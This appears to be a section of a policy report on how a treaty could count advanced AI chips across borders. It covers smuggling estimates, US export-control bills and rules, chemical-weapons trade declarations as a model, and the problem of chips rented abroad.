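An Nvidia chip may cross four or five borders before anyone switches it on. Nvidia designs it in California. TSMC makes the silicon in Taiwan, and a packaging plant, usually also in Taiwan, joins it to memory that often comes from South Korea. A company such as Dell or Super Micro builds the finished chip into a server, perhaps in Mexico or the United States. A distributor in Singapore may then sell the server to a cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia. A few years later, the cloud company may sell the server to a dealer, who resells it elsewhere.

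Billing addresses are a poor guide to where chips go. According to its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for about 18% of its revenue, but shipments there accounted for less than 2%. A treaty that relied on billing addresses would have counted more than $20 billion of hardware as Singapore's, though it went elsewhere.

Under New START, a missile began to count when it first left its factory. The same rule would put most advanced chips in Taiwan's account first, and nearly all of them would then leave for another country. The parties would therefore have to allow transfers and count each chip where it physically is, updating both the sender's and the receiver's accounts whenever a chip crosses a border.

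Second-hand sales are the hardest to record. The chip's designer and the server maker know their first customers, but a dealer who buys used servers may never have dealt with either company. Rental prices in 2026 suggest that a four-year-old H100 is still worth reselling, so many chips could change hands after years of use, when the manufacturer's records are of little help.

### What smuggling shows about counting

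American export controls are the best evidence of how well anyone can track chips in trade. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and its officials, chip companies and journalists all have reasons to look for diverted chips.

The best-known estimate for a single year comes from Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Using a probabilistic model and evidence from open sources, they estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central figure of over 100,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National*, 2025).

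The width of that range matters more for a treaty than the central figure. Its low end equals the violation size of 10,000 used in the earlier sampling calculations, and its high end is at least thirty times larger. Researchers had studied this one trade route for several years and still could not estimate the amount more precisely.

Smuggling also distorts the chip counts for individual countries. Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown attributed 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Chinese owners. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025 raises that by about 60%, to 1.78 million. The counts for countries such as Malaysia and Singapore may still include chips that have left. The world total would stay correct, but the balance between the United States and China would be wrong. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling has reached the millions of chips China would need to close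 most of the gap with the big American cloud companies.

Two criminal cases suggest that records go wrong after production. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going, according to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). The men accused in the Super Micro dummy-server case include a co-founder of the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In both cases, the alleged deception began with people who handled or ordered the servers, so even a perfect count of chips leaving TSMC would have missed it.

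On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records that senators also asked about the company's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, more federal prosecutions are very likely within a year, and smugglers are likely to adapt.

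*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, proposes closing the gap after the first sale. It recommends that the government certify chip distributors and require exporters to use approved shipping companies. Digital waybills would replace paper ones, which are easier to forge, and the shippers would report to the Commerce Department. These reports would be similar to New START's movement notices, except that private companies would send them. They would cover the trip out of the port but not what the buyer does with the chips a year later.

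CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that controls work better on chipmaking machines than on chips, because the machines are heavy, hard to install and made in small lots. In these respects they resemble missiles much more than chips do. A treaty could reasonably ban or closely track transfers of the machines and keep looser accounts of the chips.

### The American rules at the end of 2026

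Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*) on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act and two related bills. By 4 December the package had not become law.

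The two related bills would do more to change who can own chips than to count them. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines. A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward whistleblowers who report export violations. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, but it was then held at the desk.

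Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the first three bills, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". That modest level of detail is about right for national accounts, and delay-based location checks can often provide it.

*Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an official draft of the Act from July 2025, would have accepted periodic certificates from an American company that all its chips were accounted for, provided the company kept secure control of them. A domestic law can rely on such certificates because the Commerce Department can punish an American company that lies. Under a treaty, China could not punish the company, so it would want to see the chips.

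Nvidia has already started tracking some chips. On 30 November 2026, it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software uses server data and signal delay to judge whether chips are where they should be. It covers just over 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 0.5% of the 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025, though the new requirement should raise the share.

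These export controls all rely on reports from the exporting side alone, because China has no reason to tell Washington which restricted chips have arrived. A treaty might avoid this weakness by requiring both governments to declare figures that inspectors could compare.

### Declaring trade in chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers some chemicals that companies trade legally for civilian use. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. The convention sorts the chemicals it controls into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary use.

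| Schedule | Example | Who may receive it | What governments report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Other parties only, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with no onward transfer | Each transfer, generally 30 days ahead, by both governments, and again in a yearly declaration |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Other parties only, since 2000 | Yearly totals for each trading partner, above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne depending on the chemical |
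| 3 | Phosgene | Anyone, but a non-party must certify the end use | Yearly totals for each trading partner, above 30 tonnes |

The OPCW then compares what the exporting country says it sent with what the importing country says it received. The figures often differ, mostly for routine reasons. One government may record a shipment in December and the other in January. Customs officers may use different product codes, or one side may list the port where a cargo changed ships as its destination. In 2008, the parties adopted guidelines that define imports and exports as physical movements between countries and exclude goods in transit. The OPCW treats a difference as a discrepancy only if it exceeds the declaration threshold, and the governments concerned then try to explain it.

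Chips would suit this system better than chemicals in one way, because governments can count them exactly and look up the serial numbers in a disputed shipment. But the tolerances would have to be much tighter. If 10 million chips crossed a border in a year and the two sides' reports differed by 1%, the gap would be 100,000 chips, roughly the central estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024. Yearly declarations and stock balances would also be too slow. Quarterly totals would work better, with advance notice of large consignments modeled on Schedule 1.

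Comparing the two governments' reports, like the IAEA's matching of shipments with receipts, fails if both reports are false, so it works best against smugglers whom neither government protects.

The Schedule 2 rule against trading with non-parties is the closest thing to the START transfer ban that the chip trade could bear. It would give countries a strong reason to join, because those outside would lose access to chips. It would also exclude Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state and which is not a party to the chemical convention. This is an inconvenience for the chemical trade, but in a chip treaty it would cut the parties off from the place where nearly all advanced chips come from. The IAEA has avoided the same difficulty by inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States, without treating Taiwan as a member state.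 China would have to accept something similar for TSMC's factories.

### Rented chips

Renting lets a company use a chip in another country without moving it. A developer in Shanghai can train a model over the internet on servers in Malaysia. Only data crosses the border, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese public tender documents, which found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services.

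For this reason, Epoch AI estimates chip ownership and chip use separately. Its figures for Chinese ownership leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The gap between ownership and use is largest among American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million, though both own very little of this hardware. A register of owners would list nearly all of it under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and smaller cloud companies, although OpenAI was probably the largest user among the leading AI developers.

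Counting chips by user is also difficult. Google rents chips to Anthropic, so Epoch AI leaves those out of the total for Google's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, to avoid counting them twice. In 2026, SpaceX began renting some of its capacity to both Anthropic and Google, which lengthens the chain of rentals. It is also unclear who counts as the user of a chip when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the answer may change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25%.

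Outsiders can still estimate the user's share, at least for large customers. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total from the power the company says its computers draw, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% below the power-based estimate. The two methods agreed much less closely for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

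Dodge and Hochberg think rental and similar problems make it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons to count and cap. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change in the inventory. In their view, countries compete in GPU-hours (hours of work by AI chips), model weights, engineers and electricity, and none of these is "amenable to inspections or ceilings".

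A limit on the number of chips also limits GPU-hours, though loosely. Each chip can supply at most 8,760 GPU-hours a year, so a world with 10 million H100s can supply at most 87.6 billion H100-hours a year, however many companies rent them and wherever the customers are. Actual use will be lower because chips sit idle or break down.

What a ceiling on chips does not fix is each country's share. For any country,

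chips used = chips on its territory + chips rented abroad − chips rented to foreigners

Every chip that one country rents from abroad is also a chip that another country rents out to a foreigner, so the last two terms cancel in the total for all countries. The table shows this for three invented countries. Companies from country A own 800,000 of the chips in country C, and customers from country B rent 500,000 of the chips there.

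| Country | Chips on its territory | Chips its companies own | Chips its people and companies use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 10.8 million | 10 million |
| B | 2 million | 2 million | 2.5 million |
| C | 1 million | 0.2 million | 0.5 million |
| World | 13 million | 13 million | 13 million |

If B is limited to 2 million chips on its territory, it complies while using 25% more. A treaty meant to keep A and B in a fixed ratio has then failed. A treaty that caps the world's computing power still works, and so does one that requires inspectors to watch every large cluster, because they can visit the hall in C that holds the chips B rents. Both work only if C is a party. If it is not, its million chips are not counted, and B can rent as many of them as it can afford.

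The other half of Dodge and Hochberg's case is stronger. A chip count does not limit model weights, which a company or a thief can copy to chips anywhere, and it does not show what the chips are doing. They also expect Beijing to sign and then cheat, while American courts hold American companies to the rules. This fear of cheating is an argument against trusting any declaration, about chips or missiles, and no counting rule can resolve it.

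Their own alternative also needs a count. They want strict export controls on hardware, cloud access and the chips already "in the wild". To enforce these, American officials would have to find out where the chips are and who rents them, without declarations from China. But the controls have the advantage of not depending on Chinese honesty.

The United States has begun to regulate how chips are used as well as where they are. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop foreign data centres from becoming a way round the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence to use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company,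 in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent.

American law now covers where a chip goes, who owns it and who uses it. A treaty could do the same and count rented chips toward the renter's total, much as START I assigned each bomber an agreed number of warheads. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity on long-term contracts, and contracts of that size are few enough for governments to collect. The renter's government and the host's could both report them, as exporters and importers do for chemicals. The host country would still list the chips as being on its territory, so the parties would need two totals, each with its own limit.

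Short rentals would escape the count more easily. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, 10,000 H100s cost about $60 million for three months, which is little for a government or a large company. A customer could split the order among several cloud companies and place it through subsidiaries in different countries, although training a single model on scattered chips is less efficient. By the time anyone compared the yearly figures, the customer would have the finished model and the chips would be rented to someone else.
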